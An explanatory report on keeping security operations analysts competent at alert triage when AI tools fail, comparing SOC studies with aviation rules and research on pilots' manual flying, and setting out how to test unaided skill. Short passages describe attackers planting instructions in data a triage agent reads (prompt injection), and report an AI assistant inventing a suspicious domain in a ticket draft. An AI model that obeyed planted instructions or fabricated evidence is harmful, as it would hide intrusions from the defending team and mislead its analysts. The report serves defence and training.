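# Keeping security teams competent when AI tools fail, mislead or are unavailable

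## How security teams use AI and how it can fail them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. The team works from alerts, which are warnings from monitoring tools that something may be an attack. Many alerts are false alarms, though estimates of the share vary widely. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating SOC work, cites academic studies that put it near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40 to 45%. A person or a tool still has to check each alert. This first check, called triage, ends in closing the alert or passing it on for investigation.

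SOCs now hand much of this checking to AI. When the AI stops working, gives wrong answers or falls under an attacker's control, people have to do the checking unaided, meaning without AI but with the ordinary logs, search tools and documents. Whether they can still do it depends partly on how much of it they have done recently.

### One login alert, by hand and with an agent

In a hypothetical case, a finance clerk signs in from Manchester at 09:02, and the same account signs in from Lisbon, about a thousand miles away, at 09:40. A detection rule that compares the distance between logins with the time between them raises an alert, because nobody travels that far in 38 minutes.

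The analyst on shift opens the alert and checks the clerk's staff record to see what the account can reach. She searches the SIEM (security information and event management system, the searchable store of an organisation's logs) for recent logins to the account from the same city, internet provider or device. She checks the Lisbon address against threat-intelligence services, which record addresses that attackers have used. Then she looks at what the account did after 09:40, since a new mail-forwarding rule or a changed password would make an intrusion much more likely. If she finds nothing like that, and the address turns out to belong to the company's own remote-access gateway in Portugal, she records this with her evidence and closes the alert. If the address and the device were both unknown, she would pass the alert on and perhaps lock the account.

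Analysts spend very little of that time on judgement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on about fourteen months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers took shifts as analysts. They found that much of a shift went on copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting. Three analysts estimated that handling a ticket by hand took from 8 minutes for a routine one to 30 for a complex one, and up to an hour for something new. Nobody timed the manual work, so these figures rely on the analysts' recollections.

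An AI agent can collect the evidence. Here, an agent is a large language model that can call other software and choose each query based on the last result. CORTEX, which Wei and colleagues built, splits the job between several agents. One sorts the alert by type, others query user records and logs, and the last writes a report with a verdict, a short rationale and a list of the addresses and accounts involved. For logins from two places, CORTEX checks whether the places are more than 500 miles apart and the time between logins is too short for the journey. An alert that needs no action gets one of four labels, including "undetermined", which means the evidence was insufficient. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert.

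Whether an analyst or the AI closes an alert matters more than which of them gathers the evidence. In the university SOC, the agent, called the Companion, could read the SOC's systems but not change them, and an analyst decided every ticket. Other systems close the alerts they classify as harmless, so people see only the rest. If such a system wrongly closed the clerk's alert, no analyst would have reason to open it.

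### How the tool fails

Teams notice a failure most easily when the tool is unavailable. The provider may have an outage or withdraw the model, or the model's safety rules may make it refuse a question about malicious code that an analyst needs answered. When the Companion went offline for maintenance, three of the university analysts asked when it would be back.

A tool can also fail silently by accident, when it keeps running but returns bad answers that look like its good ones. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement for triage in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM, and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to AI agents of five common designs, all running on the same model. Of those alerts, 225 came from the attack. The best design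 missed 40.4% of the attack alerts (about 91), and the worst missed 70.2%.

The agents' records show one clear cause. When an agent's searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. In the clerk's case, an agent might search for later activity under the wrong form of the username, find nothing and dismiss the alert. Having the model review its own answer did not help either. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors.

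Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another makes the final decision. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed about seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other designs. This is a large improvement, but they tested the system on the same alerts whose mishandling had shaped its design. Also, 220 of the attack alerts came from two web-server rules that fired while the attacker was scanning for weaknesses, so the figures may not carry over to login alerts.

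*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), which describes another agent, similarly concludes that it is better to leave an uncertain alert to a person than to classify an attack as harmless. The advice is sound, but it depends on that person still being able to investigate the hard cases.

Finally, an attacker may have misled or compromised the tool. Much of what an agent reads during triage, such as file names, web requests and the text of emails, comes from outsiders, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. Wei and colleagues list this technique, called prompt injection, among the limitations of CORTEX. An attacker might also break into the tool or the systems that feed it. Unlike accidental errors, which occur wherever the tool is weak, the errors an attacker causes affect the alerts about the attacker's own activity. The team also can't rely on the tool to investigate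 what happened to it.

### How the people fail

An analyst's skill may have faded or never formed. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get* describes how juniors used to learn by working the same phishing lure dozens of times until they knew what normal looked like. An analyst who did that for five years and then stopped may need only a refresher, but one who joined after an AI agent took over that casework needs teaching from the start.

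People can also lose track of the current situation while keeping their skills. The Companion labelled 40 tickets "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one detection rule, which fires when a computer uses a tunnelling service that can make it reachable from the internet. Each alert looked odd by itself, but the analysts knew that students on a university network set up such tunnels all the time. That information wasn't in any system the Companion could query. An experienced analyst who has spent six months seeing only what an agent passes on will still know how to investigate a tunnel, but perhaps not which tunnels are ordinary this term or which machines a colleague is already looking into.

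Analysts may instead defer to the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. The university fieldwork is somewhat reassuring. Across 108 tickets, analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text on 98 but agreed with its verdict on only 72. On one ticket, the draft included a suspicious domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, and the analyst caught the fabrication by asking where it had come from.

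Analysts deleted the Companion's recommended action on 34 tickets, and the researchers saw no case in which an analyst added an action or chose a stronger one. The Companion may have been over-cautious, which is plausible in a queue of mostly harmless alerts. But nobody independently reworked the tickets, so the study can't show how many attacks both the Companion and the analyst missed. Managers had restricted the tool to experienced staff with at least six months in the SOC, so that errors would be less likely to slip past. Even in this group, one analyst told the researchers by the end of the study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

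The two sets of failures cause harm in combination, as when an AI tool goes down and the team has forgotten how to triage, or when the tool gives a wrong verdict and the team accepts it. The table lists the main practices for keeping a team competent and the failures each one targets.

| Practice | Tool failure it prepares for | Human failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a standard for unaided work and testing against it | All | Skill faded or never formed |
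| Unassisted exercises (practice on prepared cases, no AI allowed) | All | Skill faded or never formed |
| Manual rotation (scheduled turns of live work, unaided) | Unavailable | Skill faded; lost track of the situation |
| Justifying AI conclusions before acting on them | Wrong by accident; misled by an attacker | Deference to the tool |
| Outage drills | Unavailable | Skill faded; lost track of the situation |
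| Drills with a wrong or compromised tool | Wrong by accident; misled or compromised | Deference to the tool |

The pairings show what each practice is meant to do, and a practice can succeed at one thing without helping with a related one. For example, an analyst who does well on prepared cases every month may still know nothing about the current state of the network.

### How far AI is in use, and what staff say about their skills

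The SANS Institute, which sells security training, has surveyed SOCs every year for a decade. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports 444 responses from people in monitoring and security operations jobs. Of these respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it.

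The 43% is the troubling figure for a manager who wants to keep people competent. Where analysts pick up AI individually, nobody has settled which tasks the tool does or how anyone checks the results, so it is hard to tell which skills are going unused. Crowley worries about "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". A training company has an interest in that conclusion, but the adoption figures don't depend on it.

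In a second survey, Swimlane (2026) asked directly about skills. The company sells security automation, and in February it launched an AI product that takes over investigation work from analysts. In August and September 2026, it polled 500 security staff in the US and the UK, all at organisations that already use AI. TechCentral.ie reported that 62% said AI was helping them develop their security skills and 24% said it was limiting them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation.

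All of these are opinions. Swimlane did not test how many wrong recommendations respondents would catch, so its 92% measures only their confidence. The 62% is weak evidence about unaided work, because "security skills" can include supervising an AI tool, and someone can get better at that while getting worse at triage by hand. Roughly one in five respondents said their biggest worry was that their team would come to rely too heavily on AI recommendations. That seems at odds with the 92%, though perhaps people find over-reliance easier to imagine in colleagues than in themselves.

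Job satisfaction doesn't show whether AI is eroding skills either. AI made 92% of respondents who said it was building their skills happier in their work, and 91% of those who said it was holding their skills back. Help Net Security sensibly concludes that managers should ask about skills separately. Testing skills would be better still, because analysts who no longer work alerts by hand have little chance to notice which skills they have lost.

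### A hypothetical team

Whether a team has time for a practice depends on its staffing and workload. As an example, an invented team has 15 analysts and runs around the clock, with three people on each eight-hour shift. It receives 900 alerts a day, of which the AI closes 800 and passes 100 to analysts. Triage without AI takes 15 minutes per alert, which matches one university analyst's estimate for a usual ticket.

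Three shifts of three people give 72 analyst-hours a day. Triaging the 100 alerts the AI passes on would take 25 hours by hand, leaving 47 for investigations and other work. Triaging all 900 by hand would take 225 hours, about three times what the team has. If the AI went down for a day and the analysts did nothing but triage, they would get through 288 alerts and leave 612 unread.

Calling in every off-duty analyst would fix this only briefly. Covering the week takes 63 individual shifts, or 4.2 for each of the 15 analysts, which is close to a full working week before leave, sickness or training. However skilled they are, the analysts can't read every alert the AI tool handles, so when it fails they also need a way to decide which third to read.

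## What aviation does to keep pilots able to fly by hand

Airline pilots faced this problem decades before security analysts did. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along the route. The flight director shows steering cues that the pilot can follow by hand with the autopilot off. When any of these systems fails, the pilots have to do its work themselves, but they get little practice. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, reported that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes of flight time on average.

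The same group points out that new cockpit technology has cut the rate of fatal accidents, so nobody proposes giving it up. Regulators have tried to keep the automation while preserving pilots' own skills, and most of what they have issued is advice.

### What the regulators recommend

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. An analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors, though the alert gave no figures. The FAA reasoned that pilots who use the autopilot continuously may lose the ability to quickly recover an aircraft that gets into trouble.

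The FAA asked airlines to include hand flying in simulator training and on ordinary scheduled flights. It suggested that pilots fly by hand when workload is low and they are outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing. Pilots should leave the automation on when workload is high or the airspace requires precise flying. The FAA also warned that long flights with extra pilots aboard may leave some of them short of practice.

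In its 2016 *Recommendation 16-9*, ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, urged airlines to encourage hand flying beyond the first 1,000 feet of the climb and the last 1,000 feet of the approach. Its sources include a January 2016 audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA oversight could reduce hazards associated with increased use of flight deck automation*. Oversight is difficult because a regulator that only issues advice has no count of how often pilots follow it.

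In May 2017 the FAA adopted most of the committee's proposals in a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*. The agency wants pilots to fly the entire departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight, when conditions permit. The captain decides case by case, weighing the weather, terrain, time of day, fatigue, the crew's experience, traffic, the state of the aircraft and the demands of air traffic control.

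The 2017 alert also advises airlines to avoid blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. ACT ARC had said that it knew of no evidence for any specific target.

In November 2022, the FAA published the advisory circular *Flightpath Management*, which it lists as active. The circular starts from the principle that each pilot must always know where the aircraft is going and be fully capable of flying it there by hand. The FAA warns that airlines that require automation too much of the time may weaken the skills their pilots need when it fails. The circular names five combinations of aids that pilots should practise with, both on regular airline flights and in the simulator.

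| Autopilot | Flight director | Autothrottle | What the pilot does by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | On | Steers, following the cues |
| Off | On | Off | Steers by the cues and sets engine power |
| Off | Off | On | Steers from the basic instruments |
| Off | Off | Off | Steers from the basic instruments and sets engine power |
| On | On | Off | Sets engine power only |

The FAA advises against ranking partial combinations of aids as levels, because pilots can switch each one on or off separately and no single order fits every situation.

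The more dangerous practice belongs in the simulator, where recommended scenarios include the loss of all engines, damaged flight controls and automation that flies the aircraft somewhere the pilots did not intend. The FAA also worries that pilots know the standard exercises so well that a good result may show only that they have learned the exercise. It suggests adding surprises and, for example, flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

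Exercises should also run to their natural end. In one of the FAA's examples, the trim, which holds the nose up or down, starts to move by itself and the crew can't stop it. An instructor could end the exercise once the pilots have steadied the aircraft, but that would test only their first reaction. The FAA wants them to go on to diagnose the fault, work through the checklists, talk to air traffic control and land.

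The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (revised June 2025) found that European airlines' policies still ranged from full automation at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on normal flights. It notes that the FAA's circular suggests doing this extensively, but wants a careful assessment of the conditions first. It then recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to check how far hand-flown flights stray from normal precision, and adjust their policies.

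The two agencies disagree about how much risk to accept on today's flight to make the crew safer on a later one. Neither gives numbers for the added risk or the benefit, so both are relying on judgement.

### What is binding

All four documents are advisory. The FAA states that its circular does not have the force of law, and EASA decided that the safety concern did not warrant a mandatory directive. Binding US rules cover a narrower set of tasks.

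The best-known measure is a recency rule, which requires a person to have done a task within a set period to remain qualified for it. Under section 121.439 of the US federal regulations (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*), an airline may use a pilot only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count if it meets a set technical level and the crew runs the session as a normal flight, without instantly repositioning the aircraft.

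A pilot who falls short must make three more take-offs and landings with a check pilot watching. These must include a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, an approach on the instrument landing system (radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway) down to the lowest limit the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot can ask for more before certifying that the pilot is proficient. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes making these landings in a simulator as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights. Many domestic pilots also needed them when the pandemic cut their flying.

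Separate training rules require pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed readings, recovery from a stall or a bounced landing, and departures and arrivals. Pilots practise the more extreme ones in a full simulator.

The law requires pilots to have recently taken off and landed, and to have practised certain emergencies. The rule on recent flying does not require any hand flying between take-off and landing, or any navigation without the computer. Studies of pilots suggest that the rule leaves out some of the skills most likely to fade.

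### What the studies of pilots found

The most detailed study comes from NASA. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach with different aids switched on. In a missed approach, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

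The pilots' control of the aircraft held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the aids off. During the arrival, they missed 8% of assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with full automation, 23% when they steered by the flight director's cues, and 15% with both the autopilot and flight director off. These differences were not statistically significant.

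Pilots had the clearest trouble with control when the flying was partly automated. During the missed approach, they failed to meet 12 of 32 speed targets when they followed the flight director with the autothrottle on, and two of 32 when they flew entirely by hand. Casner and colleagues suggest that the high tempo overwhelmed the pilots. The researchers had also noticed earlier that, with the autopilot off, there were possible problems with the autothrottle or with the pilots' understanding of it. People who can do a job by hand and can supervise full automation may still struggle when they share the job with a machine.

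The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When the researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, 15 of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, so they remembered how to work the equipment. Four then failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of the errors on the researchers' list. The serious mistakes came when pilots stopped checking the chart, lost track of where they were and did not work out what had to happen next.

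For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. Five of the 16 never compared it with the other altimeters, which were working, and all five went off altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight of the 16 triggered it at least four times.

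Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers a few familiar failures and doesn't teach a general way of dealing with strange ones. Exercises for security teams could have the same weakness.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on full automation and about 7% of the time when flying entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers think that following the automation's work closely may preserve the thinking skills, but a correlation in 16 people can't establish that, and less able pilots may let their minds wander more.

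The study has other limits. All 16 pilots were volunteers and were tested only once, so nobody knows how well they would have navigated before they used the computer. The copilot worked for the researchers and offered no advice, whereas a real one might have caught some of the errors. Still, a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar split between control and thinking. After four months without flying, the pilots they had trained kept their control skills, but their procedural and mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

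Other researchers found that control skills fade too, at least when measured more finely. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline licence. They also rated their flying as better than it was, which is another reason not to rely on the confidence that security staff reported in Swimlane's poll.

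*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 pilots. The airline rostered nearly all of them for the test as part of normal duty, so the study did not rely on volunteers. The 27 long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. On the approach to Munich, the researchers disabled the autopilot and flight director, and the pilots had to follow the landing beams by hand.

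Seven of the 27 captains (26%) exceeded the limits for a licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). Haslbeck and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to everyday practice. However, the captains were 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a heavier aircraft. The first officers had also practised hand flying in their latest simulator sessions, while the captains had practised operational decisions, so the gap might partly reflect simulator training.

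*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted precision significantly better than years since flight school, total flying hours or hours on the aircraft type. Because long-haul first officers also had more difficulty than short-haul ones, age and rank can't explain the whole difference.

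A 2010 paper by Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues had already examined how airline pilots' recent flying relates to their handling of the aircraft. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, it found that flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more than total career hours. Casner and colleagues describe the loss of skill it found as "rustiness".

The studies conflict less than they appear to because they measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's team used the tighter licence limit and also measured average deviation, so a pilot could be rusty by their standard and still safe by Casner's. None of these researchers randomly assigned pilots to more or less hand flying, so the evidence that recent practice helps comes from comparing groups that also differ in other ways.

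### Whether the guidance has worked

None of these studies tested the regulators' advice. A test would measure pilots' skill before and after an airline changed its policy, or compare airlines that adopted the advice with similar ones that did not. Neither the FAA's 2017 alert nor EASA's 2025 revision of its 2013 bulletin cites such a test. In the revision, EASA instead asks airlines to monitor the effects themselves.

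Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the matter. RASG-PA, citing the International Air Transport Association (IATA), reports that loss of control in flight killed 75 people worldwide in three accidents in 2021. With so few accidents, and with aircraft and training changing all the time, a policy could be in place for years without the accident rate showing whether it helped.

The available evidence on whether pilots follow the advice is discouraging. The figure of less than five minutes of hand flying dates from eleven years after the FAA's first alert, although there is no earlier figure from the same airlines to compare it with. In an IATA survey of 5,650 pilots, 70% of those in Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline allowed and supported hand flying within specific limits.

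Permission to fly by hand may not be enough to get pilots to do it, because airlines monitor flight data for deviations, and pilots who are out of practice will deviate more. RASG-PA advises airlines to counter pilots' fear that hand flying will lead to punishment, and to accept more variation from pilots who are relearning. Airlines need the data to learn whether hand flying is safe, but pilots who expect to be blamed for deviations will leave the autopilot on.

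### How far the comparison with security holds

People in security already use aviation as a model. *The Watch Problem*, a blog post from WWT, a technology company with its own framework for automated SOCs, cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and an AirAsia flight in 2014. It argues that in both cases, pilots who had not flown by hand for years could not recover the aircraft after the autopilot disengaged. It also cites nuclear operators' compulsory simulator time and criticizes the lack of anything similar for security teams.

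WWT overstates what the FAA did when it claims that the agency "mandated recurring hand-flying qualifications". The FAA requires pilots to fly manoeuvres by hand in training and to have made recent take-offs and landings, but it only recommends hand flying on ordinary flights. A security manager who copied only the requirements would give staff periodic exercises but no practice on live work.

The post's diagnosis is also too simple. The Air France crew had lost reliable airspeed readings, the same kind of failure that made 15 of Casner's 16 pilots trigger a stall warning. Many of those pilots could handle the controls adequately but had trouble interpreting false instrument readings. More time at the controls would not necessarily have taught them this skill.

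Pilots are much easier to keep competent than analysts, partly because their task is stable and their performance can be measured. A landing beam works the same way this year as last, and a simulator can record to a fraction of a degree how far a pilot strayed from it. Analysts face changing tools and attackers who deliberately change their methods, and often nobody learns whether a closed alert was harmless. Airlines also have approved simulators that meet a defined technical standard, while a SOC has to build its own practice cases and decide whether they are realistic.

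Third, a regulator can bar a pilot from flying, while a SOC usually relies on a manager to enforce its standard, and that manager also has to clear the day's alerts. Finally, two pilots can fly the whole aircraft by hand, but the invented team could triage only about a third of its alerts without AI. The pilots' training does not cover how to choose which work to leave undone.

The FAA tells pilots to practise flying by hand when conditions are calm. A quiet night in a SOC is a less reliable sign of low risk, because an intruder may have gone unnoticed. Practising on live alerts at quiet times is still sensible, but someone should check a sample of the alerts that analysts close.

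Several lessons from aviation still apply despite these differences, and the most important concerns which skills to practise. Triage consists of working out what has happened, comparing sources and deciding what to check next. This is close to the work Casner's pilots did badly, and triage has almost no equivalent of physically controlling an aircraft. The study covered only 16 people in a different job, so it can't show how quickly analysts lose these skills. But it gives managers no reason to expect that an analyst's ability will last as well as a pilot's physical control of the aircraft.

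Casner and colleagues concluded that following a flight director's steering cues probably does too little to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. An analyst who reads an AI agent's proposed verdict, agrees and closes the alert is in a similar position, because the agent has already chosen which evidence to look at and how to interpret it.

Security teams can easily copy the practice of switching off one aid at a time. In the case of the finance clerk's two logins, the analyst could let the agent collect the records but keep its verdict hidden until she has written her own. On another day she could do the searches herself and use the agent only to check her conclusion, and on a third she could work without it. Each arrangement exercises a different part of the job. Casner's pilots had trouble with partial automation, which suggests that a team should practise every arrangement it may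 have to use, including those where only part of the tool works.

The FAA's advice to finish the exercise also applies directly. Ending an exercise when the analyst marks the Lisbon login as suspicious is like ending one when the crew has steadied the aircraft. She still has to find out what the intruder did, decide whether to lock the account, and hand the case on. Exercises should also include some unfamiliar cases, since Casner's pilots got no visible benefit from practice with odd readings.

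Aviation also has a rule for handing over control that a SOC could adopt at no cost. The pilot giving up the controls says so, the other pilot confirms it aloud, and the first says it again and looks to check that the other has them. The FAA says there should never be any doubt about who is flying. When a SOC shuts off an AI agent, someone likewise has to state which alerts the analysts now own, or each side may assume that the other has them.

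All of this assumes the person learned the job properly to begin with. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring findings about control skills may not hold if airlines cut back initial training in those skills. WWT has the same worry about junior analysts. The FAA treats manual flight as the foundation of all other training, from the first course onwards. For a SOC, that would mean new analysts learn to triage by hand before they work with the agent.

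The hardest thing to borrow from aviation is a number for how much manual practice to require. Copied literally, the recency rule would have each of the 15 analysts triage three alerts by hand every 90 days. The team would triage 45 of its 81,000 alerts this way, which would take about 11 of its 6,480 analyst-hours. But the rule applies to each type of aircraft separately, and an analyst deals with many types of alert. If the team sorted its alerts into ten families and required three cases from each, every analyst would need 30 cases, or seven and a half hours a quarter. The team would spend 112.5 hours in total, which is still less than 2% of its time.

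A team could easily manage three cases in 90 days, but no study shows that this would keep anyone able to investigate a strange login. Even the FAA, which enforces a count for take-offs and landings, rejects hourly quotas for hand flying that lack evidence. The studies do support the looser conclusion that recent work predicts present skill better than years of service. A SOC that picks a number should treat it as a guess and test its analysts to see whether it is enough.

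## Setting and testing the standard for work without AI

To find out whether its analysts practise enough, a team first has to decide what they must be able to do without the AI. A policy that experienced staff will take over during an outage isn't enough, because nobody can check it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a way to turn such a policy into something a team can test. The method is meant for any organisation that relies on an automated checker, so it needs some adapting for a SOC.

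### Writing the standard

The team has five decisions to make. The answers below are the invented team's, for alerts like the finance clerk's.

| Decision | The invented team's answer |
|---|---|
| Attacks that analysts must still catch | An outsider using a stolen staff account |
| Evidence left when the AI is gone | SIEM searches, staff records and address look-ups, but no agent summaries or verdicts |
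| Time allowed | 15 minutes from opening the alert |
| Detection target | 80% of real attacks |
| False-alarm limit | 10% of harmless cases |

Each type of attack needs its own standard, because an analyst who is good at investigating stolen accounts may be poor at analysing malicious files. Few teams could maintain a high standard for every type, so they should start with the attacks that would do the most damage if missed during an AI outage.

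Tests of work without AI can easily give misleading evidence. If the AI product also runs the address look-ups, analysts will lose those too when it fails, so a test that leaves them switched on is too easy. Gan and Gan add that people working without one tool can still be misled by other faults. If the staff records are out of date, the analyst and the AI will both misjudge the clerk's login. Gan and Gan also advise testing people on the cases they would face during an interruption. If an AI tool fails because attackers have changed their methods, analysts will face unfamiliar cases.

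The time limit must be a separate condition because the score that Gan and Gan use measures only detection. The detection target covers only the alerts that analysts open. Without AI, the invented team could triage 288 of its 900 daily alerts. If it picked them at random and caught 80% of the attacks among them, it would catch only about 26% of that day's attacks.

No study has established that 80% and 10% are the right figures. A manager has to choose them by weighing the harm from a missed intrusion against the number of needless investigations the team can handle. The standard needs both figures because an analyst could catch every attack simply by escalating every alert.

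### Scoring a test with d′

Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ (d-prime), which shows how well someone tells attacks from harmless cases:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Rates below 50% become negative, so 16% becomes about −1, and subtracting the negative z of a low false-alarm rate raises d′. An analyst who flags attacks and harmless cases at the same rate scores 0, however many attacks she catches. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV does the conversion.

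For the invented team's target, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(10%) is −1.282, so d′ must be about 2.12. Suppose the team takes a test of 50 attacks and 50 harmless cases. It catches 30 attacks (60%) and wrongly flags five harmless cases (10%). Its d′ is 0.253 + 1.282, or about 1.54, well below the target.

The same skill can produce different pairs of rates, depending on how readily analysts pass an alert on. If the team accepted false alarms on 30% of harmless cases, z(detection rate) would be 1.535 + z(30%) = 1.535 − 0.524 = 1.011, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 84%. The team would meet its 80% detection target without becoming more skilled, but it would exceed its false-alarm limit.

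Gan and Gan suggest loosening the limit in this way during an interruption, as a partial substitute for skill. How much this helps a SOC depends on who investigates the extra false alarms. Suppose the invented team does it, and that triage takes 15 minutes per alert and investigation takes another 30 for each alert passed on. If real attacks are rare, the team spends an average of 18 minutes per alert at a 10% false-alarm rate and gets through 240 alerts a day. At 30%, it spends 24 minutes per alert and gets through 180. If the team picks its alerts at random from 900, it catches 16% of all attacks at the lower rate, where it detects 60% of the attacks it triages, and 17% at the higher rate, where it detects 84%.

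The looser limit is therefore of little use to a team that is already short of time. It helps if the team has people to spare or can respond to a doubtful alert with something quicker than an investigation, such as making the account holder prove their identity again.

### How many cases a test needs

A test score is an estimate, and a small test gives a poor one. Gan and Gan use a standard formula for the uncertainty of d′, published by Gourevitch and Galanter in 1967:

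SE² = H(1 − H) / (n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀ × φ(z(F))²)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the error from testing on a limited number of cases. H is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate, n₁ the number of attacks and n₀ the number of harmless cases. The symbol φ is the height of the bell curve at that point.

For the invented team, the first term is 0.032 and the second is 0.058, so the standard error is about 0.30. The true d′ is probably within two standard errors of the estimate, between about 0.95 and 2.12. The top of that range only just reaches the target, so the test is fairly good evidence that the team falls short. Nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from the harmless cases, so the most efficient way to improve the test is to add more of them.

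The same test on fewer cases would establish almost nothing. Schwarz's *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (2021) works through a test with 14 targets and 14 non-targets. Someone who catches 10 targets and wrongly flags four non-targets has a d′ of 1.13, with a standard error of 0.50. If the same person flags more readily, catching 13 but wrongly flagging nine, d′ barely changes, at 1.10, but the standard error grows to 0.61 and the usual calculation can no longer rule out guessing. Schwarz also warns that this calculation is inaccurate for small samples, especially when a rate is close to 0 or 100%, and recommends an exact method based on the odds of flagging each kind of case.

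At 15 minutes a case, 100 cases take one analyst 25 hours. Testing all 15 people that thoroughly would take 375 hours, about 6% of the invented team's time in a quarter. Splitting one set of 100 cases among them would take only 25 hours in total, but it would measure the team's skill and reveal almost nothing about any individual's. A compromise is to give each analyst 25 cases a quarter, which would take about 94 hours in total. This would give a reasonable score for the team every quarter and for each analyst after a year, though an analyst's skill may change during that year.

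### Building the test cases

Real attacks are too rare to fill a test, so the team has to use seeded cases, which are known attacks and known harmless events prepared for the test. A careful recent example is *SIR-Bench*, from Amazon Web Services (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), which started from 129 anonymised patterns taken from past security investigations. For each pattern, the researchers set up a cloud environment like the original customer's, carried out the attack in it, and kept the resulting logs.

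A language model then suggested variations with different names, regions and timings, and engineers rejected about 15% of these because they were unrealistic or included too little evidence. The result was 794 cases, 319 of them harmless. The harmless cases took particular care because they had to look suspicious enough to raise an alert but turn out to be clearly innocent, as with a storage folder that a company had made public on purpose.

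Five engineers, each with at least three years' experience in incident response, labelled the cases. One engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it. The labeller and reviewer disagreed on about 8% of cases and settled these by discussion. A SOC whose answer key is one person's opinion should therefore expect to mark some correct answers as wrong.

Begimher and colleagues also listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each case should find, and scored their AI agent on finding them. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks but found only 41.9% of the facts that went beyond the alert. A SOC can use the same check on its analysts by marking a verdict as correct only if the analyst also names the evidence that settles it, such as the unknown device in the clerk's case.

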